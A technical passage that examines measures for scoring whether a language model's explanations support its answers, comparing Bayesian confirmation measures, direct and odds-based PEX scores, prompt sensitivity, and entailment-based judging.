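Crupi and colleagues proposed a measure, Z. If the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, Z is the rise divided by the largest possible rise, 1 − P(*a*). If the evidence lowers it, Z is the change divided by P(*a*). A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 scores 0.5 because it covers half the distance to certainty.

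The table below gives all five measures for the four cases that Crupi and colleagues used to show the disagreement. The last row adds the rise from 0.9 to 0.99.

| Change in probability | Difference | Ratio measure | Weight of evidence | Kemeny and Oppenheim | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.77 | 3.14 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 to 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
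| 0.70 to 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 3.04 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The first row has the highest weight of evidence and the lowest Z. The odds rise about 23-fold, but the hypothesis is still more likely to be false than true, so its probability has moved less than half of the way from its starting value to 1.

Eells and Fitelson use symmetry to narrow the choice of measure, accepting hypothesis symmetry but rejecting two others that may look just as natural. Learning that a drawn card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is not the seven of spades is almost no evidence about its colour. A measure should therefore not give a piece of evidence and its negation scores of equal size and opposite sign. It should also score "seven of spades" as evidence for "black" differently from "black" as evidence for "seven of spades", since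 half the deck is black.

Of the five measures that Eells and Fitelson tested, only the difference and weight of evidence passed. In the card example, weight of evidence is infinite for the seven of spades and −0.04 for any other card. The same asymmetry is reasonable for explanations. Pointing out a missing detail may give a strong reason for "deceptive", while not mentioning it gives hardly any reason for "truthful".

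Crupi and colleagues add a requirement that settles the choice between the difference and weight of evidence, which symmetry leaves open. Evidence that entails a hypothesis, or guarantees that it is true, should score higher than any evidence that leaves room for doubt. The difference fails this test because proof of an answer that already had a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1, while inconclusive evidence that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.75 scores 0.25. Of the eight formulas in their list, only Kemeny and Oppenheim's passes. Z also passes, as does weight of evidence if we count its value for a proof as infinite, because it then ranks evidence in the same order as Kemeny and Oppenheim's formula.

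| Measure | Zero if nothing changes | Antisymmetric | Additive | Independent of the prior | Highest for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ratio measure | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Crupi and colleagues prefer Z on theoretical grounds and because of an experiment on how people judge evidence. For scoring a model's explanations, independence from the prior seems more important. If a classifier usually starts out confident in the answer, the difference between its posterior and prior probabilities would have little room to rise above zero. Z would also vary with the classifier's initial confidence, even if the Bayes factor stayed the same. An explanation with a Bayes factor of 4.75 has a Z of 0.75 if the answer's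 prior probability is 0.8, but only 0.27 if it is 0.1.

Weight of evidence is very sensitive to small changes in probability near certainty. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 has a weight of 2.30, although the model is practically sure in both cases, and a small error in either probability can change the score considerably. The difference between the two probabilities is also more useful to someone who only wants to know how much more likely the answer has become.

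### Explanations that a model samples for its own answer

Turing's results on average factors and average weights put two limits on the direct scores of explanations that a model samples for its own answer. The answer stated in the prompt counts as the true hypothesis only because the model wrote the explanation from that prompt, so the limits hold even if the answer is wrong.

The average score cannot be negative. To find it, we multiply the score of each possible explanation by the probability that the model writes it, and add up the results:

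average = Σ P(*e* | *a*) × log [P(*e* | *a*) / P(*e* | not-*a*)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The proof uses the fact that log *u* is never greater than *u* − 1. Reversing the sign of the average turns the fraction upside down, which gives

−average ≤ Σ P(*e* | *a*) × [P(*e* | not-*a*) / P(*e* | *a*) − 1] = Σ P(*e* | not-*a*) − Σ P(*e* | *a*)

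The last sum is 1, because it covers everything the model could write after *a*. The sum before it is at most 1. The right side is therefore zero or less, so the average is zero or more. The average is zero only if the model would write every explanation with the same probability after either answer.

Suppose a model can write only three explanations of a review.

| Explanation | Probability after "deceptive" | Probability after "truthful" | Score for "deceptive" |
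|---|---|---|---|
| The review gives no specific examples | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 |
| The review uses a lot of positive language | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The review describes an unusual detail | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 |

If the model has answered "deceptive", its explanations score 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.64 on average. The average is positive because half of the explanations support the answer and only one in ten counts against it.

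Very negative scores must also be rare. Take the Bayes factor against the answer, P(*e* | not-*a*) / P(*e* | *a*). Its average over the explanations that the model writes for *a* is at most 1, because multiplying by P(*e* | *a*) cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of P(*e* | not-*a*). By Markov's inequality, the rule behind the earlier limits on factors of 7.4 and 100, it can reach *K* or more at most 1 time in *K*. A score of −*t* or less means that the factor against the answer is at least exp(*t*). Therefore

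share of explanations scoring −*t* or less ≤ exp(−*t*)

In natural logarithms, at most 37% can score −1 or less, and at most 0.7% can score −5 or less. In the example with three explanations, the limit for scores of −1.61 or less is 20%, and the actual share is 10%.

The inequality does not usefully limit how many scores can fall just below zero, because exp(0) is 1. Suppose a model writes one explanation with a probability of 0.9 after its answer and 0.99 after the alternative, and another with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01. The first scores about −0.10 and the second 2.30, for an average of 0.14. Nine out of ten explanations would then be "inconsistent" by Zhao and Daumé's definition, although each counts only slightly against the answer. The size of the negative scores is therefore more informative than a high share of them.

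Scores can vary widely even when their average is high. Turing also found that if scores are measured in natural logarithms and follow a normal distribution, their variance is twice their average. Scores averaging 2 would then have a standard deviation of 2, and about one explanation in six would score below zero. Good called this spread disturbingly large for radar, where engineers use the same mathematics to detect signals.

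Neither limit depends on Bayes' rule, so both hold for the direct scores of any language model that samples from its own probabilities. They don't hold if the experimenter changes the sampling. For example, to build training data, Zhao and Daumé drew half of their explanations at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable words more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. The limits also don't have to hold for the odds-based score, and Zhao and Daumé report odds-based scores that violate them.

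### Explaining what the model has already read

The model has the review and could detect from it that the review gives no specific examples, so it is not obvious why an explanation that correctly includes this point should change the odds at all.

Good dealt with a similar question after the philosopher Seidenfeld criticised his definition. In Seidenfeld's example, two trials are each equally likely to come out as 0 or 1, but the probability that both are 1 is 0.05. Learning that the first result is 1 raises the odds of "both are 1" from 1/19 to 1/9, and lowers the odds of "the second is 1" from 1 to 1/9. Once we know the first result is 1, the two hypotheses are equivalent, so Seidenfeld thought it incoherent for the same evidence to support one and undermine the other.

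Good replied that the hypotheses were not equivalent before the evidence arrived, and that the evidence has no further weight afterwards. If we already know *e*, its probability is 1 under both hypotheses, so its weight is log 1, or 0, and giving it any more weight would count it twice.

A related difficulty in philosophy is the problem of old evidence, in which a known fact cannot make a theory more probable, even if it is one of the best reasons to believe the theory. Eells and Fitelson avoid it by assuming that the evidence is not yet known, but that assumption doesn't hold for an explanation that points back to the review. Zhao and Daumé do not discuss this problem, so what follows is an inference from their formulas, not a published finding.

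The direct score can differ from zero because it uses the probability that the model *writes* the words, not the probability that they are true. The review certainly lacks specific examples, but a writer who has to justify "deceptive" is more likely to mention this than one who has to justify "truthful". The direct score therefore measures how well someone who has the review could tell from the explanation which answer the writer was justifying.

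The odds-based score depends on how the model responds to the text labelled "Analysis". The model may treat the text as written by someone who knows the answer, give more weight to a feature of the review that it had overlooked, or accept a claim that is not in the review. Such a claim could be useful background knowledge, such as how real guests usually write, or it could be made up.

This makes low scores hard to interpret, because a good reason that the model has already used can score the same as a reason that supports neither answer. Suppose a model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.9, mainly because the review has no specific examples, and its explanation says so. If the model had already given this reason its full weight, the probability would stay at 0.9 and the explanation would score 0. "A lot of positive language" could also score 0, because it fits either answer. Explanations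 that accurately report what produced the answer may be especially likely to score low despite giving good reasons.

One remedy is to score the explanation without the review. The experimenter would ask the model whether a review is truthful or deceptive, measure its log-odds when it sees only the explanation, and subtract its log-odds when it sees neither the explanation nor the review. A statement such as "The review gives no specific examples" would then add new information, because the model hasn't seen the review.

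Additivity shows how the two scores are related. Let *x* be the review. For a coherent reader, the review and the explanation have the same total weight in either order:

W(*x*) + W(*e* | *x*) = W(*e*) + W(*x* | *e*)

W(*e* | *x*) is the explanation's score when the reader also has the review, and W(*e*) is its score when the reader does not. Suppose the reader starts at even odds, the review alone raises the odds to 9 to 1, and the explanation alone raises them to 4 to 1. If the odds with both are still 9 to 1, the explanation adds nothing to the review, so W(*e* | *x*) is 0, while W(*e*) is log 4, or 1.39.

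The table shows roughly what to expect from a careful reader. It is not based on an experiment.

| Explanation of "deceptive" | Score with the review | Score without the review |
|---|---|---|
| A true reason that the reader has already taken into account | Near zero | Positive |
| A true reason that the reader had overlooked | Positive | Positive |
| A false claim about the review | Near zero or negative | Positive |
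| A reason that fits either answer | Near zero | Near zero |

If the reader doesn't see the review, the score measures whether the explanation's reasons would favour the answer if they were true. This is close to what support means, but the reader cannot check the reasons, so a false claim may score as well as a true one. When the reader also has the review, the score measures what the explanation adds for someone who can check it. If the score is positive without the review but near zero with it, that suggests the explanation is either redundant or false, and someone would have to compare it with the review to find out which.

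Leaving out the review may also make the models respond unpredictably, because Zhao and Daumé trained them to classify complete reviews. Neither version of the score would catch an explanation that simply restates the answer. "This review is fake" would probably score well as support for "deceptive" in both, although it gives no reason.

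## Estimating the score from a language model

Anyone who can run a model and read the probabilities it assigns to words can calculate both forms of the PEX score. The experimenter supplies the whole text, and the model gives the probability of each word in it.

### The two procedures

The prompt for the direct score asks "Is this review truthful or deceptive?", gives the review, states "Answer: Deceptive" and then asks "Can you explain the main reasons why the review is deceptive?" To score an explanation of "deceptive":

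1. Place the explanation after this prompt and take the logarithm of the probability of each word, given everything before it.
2. Add up the logarithms.
3. Change "deceptive" to "truthful" in the stated answer and in the request for reasons, leave the explanation as it is, and add up the logarithms again.
4. Subtract the second total from the first.

In the earlier example, the words "Lacks specific details" had probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after "deceptive". The table adds invented probabilities for the same words after "truthful".

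| Word | Probability after "deceptive" | Probability after "truthful" | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| specific | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| details | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Whole explanation | 0.06 | 0.012 | 1.61 |

Most of the score comes from "Lacks", although that word gives no reason by itself. Once that word is in the context, the rest of the phrase is easy to predict after either answer. The total score for a sentence is therefore more meaningful than the score for any one word.

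The odds-based score needs only the probabilities of the two answers:

1. Give the model the question and the review, and take the log-odds of its answer from the probabilities of "Truthful" and "Deceptive".
2. Give it the same question and review followed by "Analysis:" and the explanation, and take the log-odds of the same answer again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second.

The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If the model gives "Truthful" 0.4, "Deceptive" 0.1 and other words the remaining 0.5, the odds of "Truthful" over "Deceptive" are still 4. Short answers also make this step simple. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that on multiple-choice tests, predicting the letter of an answer is much easier than predicting its full text.

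### Length, fluency and fine-tuning

Zhao and Daumé give two reasons for using the odds-based score. The direct score requires density estimation, which here means estimating how the model spreads probability over all the texts it could write. They consider this less reliable than estimating the probabilities of two labels. They also note that a text's length affects its probability.

Each extra word lowers the probability of an explanation, but the direct score compares the same words after two different answers, so most of this effect cancels. Small differences still add up. If the difference for each word has a random error of about 0.1, the errors partly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.5 over 25 words and 1 over 100 words. Constant errors are worse because they don't cancel. If one answer makes the model slightly more likely to write in the explanation's general style, by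 0.02 per word, a 100-word explanation gains 2 points. That is enough to reach Zhao and Daumé's threshold for consistency, even if the explanation gives no reason for the answer.

Dividing the score by the number of words would not solve this. A ten-word reason with a weight of 2 averages 0.2 per word. Adding 30 words of filler leaves the total at 2 but lowers the average to 0.05, although the explanation supports the answer just as much.

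The probability of an explanation means little without a comparison, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo explain both correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured each explanation's average log-probability per token. The mean was slightly higher for explanations of correct answers, but the two distributions overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. Fluency accounts for much of a text's probability, and a model can explain a wrong answer fluently.

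Becker and Soatto compared different explanations, each after its own answer, rather than the same explanation after both answers, so their result isn't direct evidence against the direct score. It does rule out the shortcut of using only the numerator and treating any explanation to which the model assigns high probability as a good one.

The odds-based score requires the model's prior log-odds to be meaningful. Llama-2 and Mistral, two of the models in Zhao and Daumé's experiments, initially classified reviews little better than chance. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all their models, continuing their training on reviews paired with the correct answers. This raises log *M*(*a* | *q*), the log-probability of the correct answer after the question. The models made 20 passes through their training reviews, 960 of hotels and 1,200 of Amazon products. On separate sets of reviews, they reached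 F1 scores (which balance false alarms against misses) of 94% for hotels and 93% for products.

The resulting PEX scores measure how an explanation affects a specialised classifier, which may respond differently from the original chat model. The classifier's training examples also had no "Analysis" between the review and the answer.

### Why the two scores need not agree

Bayes' rule makes the direct and odds-based scores equal only if all the probabilities come from one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of answer and explanation. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that no single distribution over texts fits all the probabilities of masked models, which learn to fill in blanks. GPT-2, which writes from left to right like the models in the PEX experiments, does have such a distribution, because multiplying its word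 probabilities gives the probability of the whole text.

But a language model's joint distribution is over texts, not over answers and explanations. The direct score uses texts in which the answer comes before the explanation, and the odds-based score uses texts in which it comes after. No rule of probability connects the model's probabilities for these two different strings of words. The two scores should match only if the model treats both strings as expressing the same facts in a different order.

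*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a related question about word order. In theory, a text has the same total probability whether it is predicted forwards or backwards, as long as all the predictions come from one true distribution. But studies the paper reviews found that models trained on forward text predicted better than models trained on reversed text.

The two scores could differ in the earlier numerical example, where the direct score was 1.56 and Bayes' rule required the probability of "truthful" to rise from 0.8 to 0.95. If it rises only to 0.85, the odds go from 4 to about 5.7 and the odds-based score is 0.35. The direct score measures how strongly the stated answer affects the explanation the model writes, while the odds-based score measures how strongly the explanation affects the model's answer. A model may be better at writing an explanation for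 a given answer than at drawing conclusions from an explanation it reads.

### Tests of whether models update by Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the same two quantities on a different task. In one item, about a speaker's favourite author, they measured how much more probable the words "I prefer reading social observers" were after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" than after the same sentence about William Shakespeare. They then put the preference first and measured how much it raised the odds of Austen over Shakespeare. They repeated this for 6,460 combinations of evidence, pairs of options and preceding conversation, running the model separately for each probability.

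The table shows the smallest and largest model listed for each of the five families tested, with size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A perfectly coherent model would have a correlation of 1, a slope of 1 and agreement on direction in every case.

| Model family | Size | Correlation | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 64% / 68% |
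| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.00 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 64% / 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.31 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 70% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 74% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.77 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 74% / 76% |

The two quantities are clearly related, more closely in larger models, but even in the best model they point in opposite directions about a quarter of the time. The slopes show that the odds move less than half as far as Bayes' rule requires. If the same slopes applied to explanations, a direct score of 2 would correspond to an odds-based score of only about 0.6 to 1, so a threshold of 2 could not suit both scores.

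The gap may be wider for explanations, because Imran and colleagues found that the slope fell as the evidence became less probable. Their evidence was often a short phrase, and an explanation of two or three reasons is far less probable as an exact string of words. But they tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the chat models that Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned may behave differently.

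They measured coherence by correlation instead of by the average error because agreement between the two quantities isn't enough by itself. A model that gave every word the same probability would never change its odds or give evidence a higher probability after one option than after another. Both quantities would always be zero, so they would agree perfectly.

Another test is whether a model's changes of belief are predictable. Someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect the next piece of evidence to move their belief in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have moved it already. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures departures from it by fitting a straight line that predicts the change in a model's belief from its starting belief. The slope of the line is the Martingale Score. A positive slope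 means the model tends to become surer of what it already favoured.

The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step, covering six models, three system prompts and three kinds of question: forecasts, disputed opinions and decisions on academic papers. The three exceptions all involved decisions on papers and a prompt telling the model to keep to its initial view. The effect at each step was small. GPT-4o scored 0.067 on disputed opinions without a system prompt, so a claim that started at 0.9 would gain about 0.03 more per reasoning step than one that started at 0.5.

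A tendency like this would raise the odds-based score of a model's explanations of its own answers, because the model would move towards its answer regardless of how good the reasons were. The evidence for this effect is indirect, because He et al. tracked the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning, whereas the odds-based score uses the model's probabilities after it reads a finished explanation.

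Newer models may be more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models obeyed the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an outcome to equal the average of its probabilities in each possible state of affairs, weighted by how likely each state is. The questions concerned short records such as an inspection log, and each model gave the probabilities in separate conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds. Errors that small would hardly affect a PEX score. But estimating probabilities from records is a different task from judging hotel reviews, and unlike Zhao and Daumé's models, these had not been fine-tuned for a single task.

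Potash also found that larger departures were associated with larger errors relative to the true probabilities in every model tested. The gap between an explanation's direct and odds-based scores might similarly indicate error in those scores. An experimenter could calculate both scores and treat an explanation as undecided if they have opposite signs.

### When a confident model becomes slightly less confident

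Suppose a model assigns its answer a probability of 0.99 without an explanation and 0.95 with one. The odds fall from 99 to 19, so the odds-based score is log(19/99), or −1.65. Zhao and Daumé would call the explanation inconsistent, although the model's answer is still 19 times as probable as the alternative.

The table shows how the score depends on the starting point when the final probability is always 0.95.

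| Probability before the explanation | Probability after it | Odds-based score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | −1.65 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | −3.96 |

If an explanation gave real evidence against the answer, a fall in the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 should count as a substantial loss in weight of evidence, because the probability of the alternative would have risen fivefold. But something other than the explanation's reasons may have caused the fall.

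Fine-tuning taught the models to answer straight after the review. Inserting an analysis before the answer creates a kind of prompt that was absent from fine-tuning, and this may make a model's probabilities less extreme whatever the analysis contains. If the extra text shrinks the model's log-odds by 36%, a prior log-odds of 4.60 becomes 2.94, which is the fall from 0.99 to 0.95. With the same shrinkage, a model that starts at 0.8 would lose only 0.50 in log-odds. The most confident predictions would therefore have the lowest scores, even if every explanation were equally good. Training on the same reviews 20 times may well have made the models very confident.

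This may have happened in Zhao and Daumé's experiment with their Mistral model. A coherent model's scores for explanations of its own answers cannot average below zero, but they sampled up to 80 explanations for each hotel review, and even the highest score for each review averaged −2.1 across reviews. It seems unlikely that none of the explanations gave a reason for the model's answer. A prompt that lowers every score would explain the low scores more easily, though a model that responds badly to explanations in general would produce the same result.

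Zhao and Daumé do not report a control that could show whether the explanation itself affects the score. The experimenter would replace the explanation with neutral text of about the same length and layout, such as a plain description of what the review covers, and calculate the score again. If the neutral text also scores −1.65, as the explanation did, the explanation had no effect of its own.

The score of neutral text, *n*, can also serve as a correction:

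C′(*e*) − C′(*n*) = log-odds of *a* given *q* and *e* − log-odds of *a* given *q* and *n*

Both scores subtract the same prior log-odds, which cancel, so the corrected score compares two prompts that each contain an analysis. Suppose the model's probability for the answer falls from 0.99 to 0.97 after an explanation and to 0.95 after neutral text. The explanation's original score is −1.12, but its corrected score is 0.53. The explanation therefore supports the answer slightly, though it would have counted as inconsistent without the correction.

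Neutral text needs to be chosen carefully, because a paragraph about the weather may confuse the model more than an ordinary explanation would, and a summary of the review may highlight a detail that favours one answer. Averaging over several texts would reduce the influence of any one of them. It would also help to score explanations written for other reviews, which have a similar style but different content, and the model's explanation of the opposite answer to the same review. If the explanations for both answers lower the log-odds of the model's answer by the same amount, the model is responding to the presence of an explanation and not to which answer it supports.

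Including some analyses in the fine-tuning data would make the format familiar to the model, but the analyses would have to be neutral. If they were real explanations of the correct answers, the model could learn to copy the conclusion of whatever analysis it was given.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Zhao and Daumé checked whether the odds-based score depends on how the prompt presents the explanation. They used three versions.

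| Version | Wording before the review | Label before the explanation | Wording before the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Is this review truthful or deceptive?" | "Answer" | "Therefore, this review is" |
| 2 | "Please classify the following review as either truthful or deceptive" | "Answer" | "Hence, this review is" |
| 3 | "Evaluate the authenticity of this review" | "Analysis" | "Answer: This review is" |

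They then compared how each pair of versions ranked the same explanations, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of explanation pairs that both versions put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that the versions agree on (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs. Two unrelated rankings would agree on half of them.

The table gives the 90% confidence intervals from the paper, with the share of pairs ranked alike at the middle of each interval.

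| Model | Versions 1 and 2 | Versions 1 and 3 | Versions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.42–0.52 (74%) | 0.33–0.44 (69%) | 0.52–0.60 (78%) |
| Mistral | 0.21–0.33 (64%) | 0.48–0.56 (76%) | 0.38–0.48 (72%) |
| Yi-1.5 | 0.37–0.47 (71%) | 0.50–0.58 (77%) | 0.40–0.50 (73%) |

Zhao and Daumé conclude that the scores are "relatively robust" to the wording, which seems generous, since changing a few words that have nothing to do with the explanation reverses the order of 22% to 36% of pairs. Versions 1 and 2 are the most alike in layout, yet for Mistral they agree least. This much agreement is probably enough for comparing averages over hundreds of explanations, where many of the reversals cancel out. It is too low to show that one explanation of a review is better than another, unless their scores are far apart.

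Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If one version lowered every score by 3, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1, but many more explanations would fall below zero. The check therefore does not show whether the share of inconsistent explanations depends on the wording. An experimenter would have to report that share for each version to show this.

The correlations may even be too high. Zhao and Daumé describe three ways of asking for the answer after the explanation but none for asking before it. If they subtracted the same prior log-odds in all three cases, a review with an extreme prior would have three extreme scores whatever the explanation contributed, which would raise the correlations.

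Wider research on prompts is only partly reassuring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and concluded that models are more robust to rewording than people had believed. They attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to evaluation methods that overlook correct answers phrased differently, including log-likelihood scoring, which the PEX score also relies on.

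The most probable next word can also differ from the answer a model gives when it writes freely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared the two on a set of cybersecurity questions. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the evaluators ranked the options by probability and 45.7% when it wrote out its answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by ranking and 85.9% by writing. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) found that rankings of statements by their likelihood diverge from answers to direct questions, depending on a model's size and later training. Before calculating a PEX score, it is therefore worth checking that the most probable answer is the one the model gives. For a model that reasons at length before answering, the probabilities straight after the question may have little to do with its final answer.

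### When the probabilities are hidden

Zhao and Daumé note that their method cannot be applied directly to models that return only text, which include some of the most widely used ones. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* left GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its comparison because the interfaces it used did not provide the necessary probabilities. Several workarounds exist, but none is as good as reading the probabilities directly.

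The experimenter can ask the question many times, with and without the explanation, and estimate the odds from how often the model gives each answer. This works best when the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. If the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, the true score is −1.65, but an estimate from 100 answers to each prompt has a standard error of about 1.1, too large to rule out zero. There is also a 37% chance that all 100 answers to the prompt with probability 0.99 will be the same, which makes the estimated odds infinite. With 1,000 answers to each prompt, the standard error falls to about 0.35.

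Pooling answers from many questions reduces the number of times each question must be asked. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs described by their safety, efficacy and other attributes. They asked each prompt only three times, but fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 answers for each combination of topic, model and setting. A logistic regression predicts log-odds from a weighted sum. Across all the regressions, the predictions matched 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. A similar regression could estimate how far explanations of a certain kind shift the log-odds on average, but not the score of any single explanation.

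Sampling cannot give the direct score in the same way, because a model almost never writes the same explanation twice. Instead, an experimenter could tell the model that a coin toss decided which answer the explanation's writer had to defend, then ask it many times which answer that was. The coin toss gives the two answers even prior odds, so the log-odds of the replies would equal the direct score if the model were coherent.

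**Stated probabilities.** Asking the model to state a probability takes far fewer requests. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying how models give way to users' opinions, asks a model to estimate probabilities and compares its updates with Bayes' rule. Similarly, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate the chances that a man or a woman at a hospital was the doctor and not the nurse, then calculated what each posterior should have been from the model's own priors and likelihoods. An experimenter could calculate both forms of the PEX score from the same three kinds of estimate (priors, likelihoods and posteriors).

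Rounding is a serious problem near certainty. A reported 99% could stand for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, a range of 1.1 in log-odds. Stated probabilities may also differ from those the model uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured models' beliefs about their opponents in games and found that, in early rounds, beliefs read from inside the models followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs did. Freedman and Toni cite their own 2025 work, in which models' reported credences broke basic rules of probability. Potash's results suggest that the newest models do better, at least on questions about simple records.

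Such numbers can also be checked for coherence before anyone relies on them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for reading a model's outputs as posterior probabilities, and tests it both across separate conversations and within one. The odds-based score needs the test across separate conversations, because the model should give its second estimate without access to the first. Otherwise, it may adjust the second to look reasonable beside the first.

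He et al. had another model, GPT-4o, rate how strongly each step of a model's reasoning expressed belief in the claim. On small samples, its ratings correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72. This method suits long reasoning, but an explanation written to defend an answer will usually sound confident, so the ratings would show little about the reasons it gives.

A second model is more useful for calculating the PEX score itself. An experimenter could take an explanation from a closed model and calculate the score from an open model's probabilities. The score would show whether the explanation favours the answer for the open model, which may have different information about hotel reviews and a different prior. If an explanation leaves the odds unchanged for several open models, its reasons probably fit either answer, but this would not show how the closed model would respond.

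## Other measures: entailment, simulation and added information

A PEX score requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. Other measures of explanations don't need these probabilities, so they also work for closed models. An experimenter can ask a judge whether the answer follows from the explanation, or train a second model to predict the answer and measure how much the explanation helps. Most of these measures compare the answer with the alternative only indirectly, if at all.

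### Judging whether the answer follows from the explanation

To check whether an explanation entails the answer, a person or a language model reads both and assigns a label such as "entails", "contradicts" or "neutral".

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, assessed explanations by four models, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT. They called an explanation consistent if a human reader would judge that it entails the answer, and factual if it agrees with the text the model was given. In one example, the question was whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT took the right birth years from the text, 1835 for Atzerodt and 1808 for Johnson, but answered "George Atzerodt". The explanation is factual but inconsistent, and it should also have a negative PEX score because the dates favour the alternative.

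The table gives InstructGPT's results as percentages of the 250 test questions for each task.

| Task | Order of writing | Correct answers | Consistent explanations | Factual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts about people and their jobs | Explanation first | 58.4 | 64.8 | 72.8 |
| Invented facts about people and their jobs | Answer first | 54.8 | 95.2 | 51.6 |
| Questions with misleading paragraphs | Explanation first | 62.0 | 91.2 | 79.6 |
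| Questions with misleading paragraphs | Answer first | 54.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 |
| Natural language inference | Answer first | 62.0 | 98.8 | not judged |

In the last row, at least 36.8% of the questions received a wrong answer with a consistent explanation. An explanation can support a wrong answer, so this is not a fault in the measure, but it makes consistency a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Factuality was a better guide. On the invented facts with the answer first, factual explanations went with correct answers and nonfactual ones with wrong answers in 89.6% of cases. Consistency matched correctness in 57.2% of cases.

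More recent work uses a language model as the judge. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, trained two models to classify social media posts, for instance as hateful, offensive or normal, and to explain each label. GPT-4o-mini then read the label and the explanation, without the post, and decided whether the explanation was logically consistent with the label. It chose "entail" for 96.4% to 99.6% of the explanations, depending on the model, dataset and training method. One of the researchers independently judged 150 of the explanations, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

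The kappa shows that GPT-4o-mini applied the instructions much as a person would, but not that the instructions detect support for one label over another. For one post, the Llama model chose "offensive" and then, after further training on the other model's explanations, "hate". Both explanations start by saying that the post uses a derogatory word to insult and demean gay people. The one for "offensive" adds that such language is rude and hurtful, and the one for "hate" adds that it attacks a group because of its sexual orientation. Each ends by stating its label.

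Nghiem and colleagues do not report the verdicts on these two explanations, but GPT-4o-mini would probably have passed both, because each gives a reason that fits the definition of its label. The observation they share favours "hate", since the dataset defines hate speech as language that attacks a group on grounds such as sexual orientation. A judge shown only the label "offensive" has no reason to notice this.

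A text that could be true cannot strictly entail two incompatible answers. But hardly any reason for calling a review deceptive strictly entails that it is deceptive, so a judge who insisted on entailment would reject nearly every explanation. In practice, judges accept reasons that merely fit the answer, and a reason can fit both answers, as GPT-4's appeal to positive language does.

One remedy would be to run the judge on the same explanation twice, in separate conversations, once with the predicted answer and once with the alternative. An explanation would pass only if the judge accepted it for the prediction and rejected it for the alternative. "A lot of positive language" would then fail as long as the judge treated both answers alike. The verdicts would still be coarse, because a reason that fits both answers but fits one much better could receive "entail" twice. The experimenter would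 also have to delete any sentence that states the answer, such as the last sentence of the Llama explanations, because otherwise the judge could just match the labels.

### Helping an observer predict the answer

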